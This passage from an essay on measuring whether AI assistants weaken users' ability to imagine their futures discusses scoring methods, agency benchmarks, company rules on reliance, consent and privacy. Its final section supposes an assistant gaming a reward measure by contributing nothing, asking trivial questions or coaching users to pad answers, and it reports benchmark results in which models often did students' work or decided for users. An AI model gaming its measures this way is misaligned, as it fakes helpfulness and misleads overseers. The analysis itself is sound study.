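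Scoring errors are more serious when they differ between the groups. Chatbots tend to write long sentences, and people who have read many of their scenes might start to do the same. A program that counts words could score this habit as better imagining. The picture task is meant to catch such changes, but the program often misclassifies episodic and non-episodic content in picture descriptions, so people may need to score those by hand.

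Transcripts of spoken answers also need punctuation, because the program works sentence by sentence. When its developers added punctuation to 100 poorly transcribed memories, the program confused the two kinds of content much less often.

Human raters who don't know which assistant each participant used should score several hundred descriptions from each group. If the scoring program counts one more detail per event in the draft-first group than the raters do, the researchers can correct for that bias. A high overall correlation between the program's scores and the raters' would not reveal it.

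### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Companies often release new models within three months, before the study could finish. Benchmarks are faster because they test how a model behaves with simulated users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that may support people's ability to shape their own future. Two of these, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning, are especially relevant to life planning.

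In the tests of important decisions, a simulated user asks the model to decide something for them, such as whether to quit a job. The user gives reasons why it should and says they will act on the answer. In the learning tests, a model starts with ten points and loses seven for giving away the answer and four for not asking guiding questions. Across all six behaviours, the researchers found low to moderate support for users' agency.

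The learning tests are easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the simulated user explicitly asks for guidance rather than the answer. The office worker is more likely to ask for a description of her life as a nurse without mentioning that she wants to practise imagining it.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations of up to six exchanges. In one example, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course presses the model to decide, perhaps mentioning a close deadline. The model passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options using their own interests, but not if it only compares the two courses.

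The table gives the average pass rates of the ten models tested.

| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |

Learning had the lowest pass rates of the 14 areas tested. In tests for behaviours that could harm learning, such as completing a student's work without teaching anything, the models showed the behaviour about 84% of the time. They also supported independent reasoning less often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults, which is worrying if missing practice harms young people more.

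These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Reviewers found that these users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of sampled conversations. Another AI model judged the results, and most expert reviewers agreed with its judgment in 83.3% of the cases they checked.

More importantly, neither benchmark tests whether a person gets better or worse at anything. A model can pass by asking the learner what matters to her, even if a real learner would close the app then. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based many of their criteria on research with people, but no one has tested whether a higher score goes with better unaided imagining. The proposed study could do so by comparing how well users of the higher-scoring and lower-scoring versions imagine their futures alone.

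### What the companies' rules say about dependence

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should treat the request differently if they have said they want to improve their skills. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec discourages behaviour that could contribute to users' isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

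The OpenAI rule would not obviously apply to the office worker. She might feel no attachment to ChatGPT and see her friends every week, but still let it do all her imagining. Anthropic's rule could apply, but a request for a scene doesn't show whether she would endorse relying on Claude. The benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using a fixed standard of good behaviour, so they may penalise help that a user has sensibly chosen. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores.

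At the end of the study, researchers could show participants how the two groups did and ask which version they would choose. If people who used the draft-first version had become worse at imagining their futures and objected to the loss, it would be hard to argue that they endorsed their reliance. If they were content with the loss, the company would have a better case for offering that version, at least to adults who understood the trade-off.

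### Consent, privacy and people at risk

Participants should know that they are in an experiment, that the assistant may respond to planning requests in different ways, and that they will take tests alone. They don't need to know which version the researchers expect to do better. Knowing about the tests might make both groups try harder to imagine for themselves, so the study could underestimate how much the two versions differ in ordinary use.

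Conversations about the future are unusually private. The office worker's plans may reveal her savings, her doubts about her marriage and things she hasn't yet told her manager. Her conversations also contain information about her husband and Priya, who never agreed to take part. The company could code the conversations on its own systems and give outside researchers only the counts, linked to test scores by a random number. Human raters would still need to read some of the text to check the coding, so the company should ask for separate permission and remove names first. Participants should be able to leave the study and have their data deleted without losing access to the assistant.

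Outside researchers should control the random assignment and publish the analysis plan in advance, since the company has an interest in the result.

Participants should be able to get help without finishing an imagining exercise. If a participant mentions suicidal thoughts, the assistant should immediately stop following the study's instructions and respond as it would to any user in danger, including by directing them to people who can help. The ask-first version should also adapt when someone can't picture anything, perhaps by offering a smaller cue, such as asking whether they are seeing anyone this week, or by helping with whatever they need that day.

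The study could include people with a history of suicidal thoughts if researchers provided clinical support and an independent committee compared hopelessness and suicidal thoughts between the groups during the study. The committee could stop the study if one version appeared harmful, but it would probably miss rare harms. If one person in 200 had a crisis within three months, each group of 562 would have about three, and even twice as many in one group could easily be due to chance.

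### When the measure becomes the target

A company that found a useful measure would be tempted to train its assistant to score well on it, but the assistant could do so without helping the user. Suppose an office worker is trying to decide whether she wants to be a nurse. An assistant rewarded for the share of details that came from her could contribute nothing, and one rewarded for the number of details could keep asking about trivial ones, such as the colour of the ward's curtains.

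Even the unaided test could become a poor target. An assistant could coach people to mention a time, a place, a smell and a feeling in every answer, which would raise their scores without improving their judgement about what to do with their lives. Similarly, Sturgeon and colleagues discourage people from treating their benchmark as a score to maximise, because it measures a few selected behaviours and people disagree about what agency involves.

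The company could still use records and benchmarks to find versions worth testing. It should keep the unaided test out of training and use new cues each time, so that neither the assistant nor its users can prepare for particular questions. It should repeat the study after major changes to the assistant, because a measure that predicted people's ability with one model may not predict it with the next.
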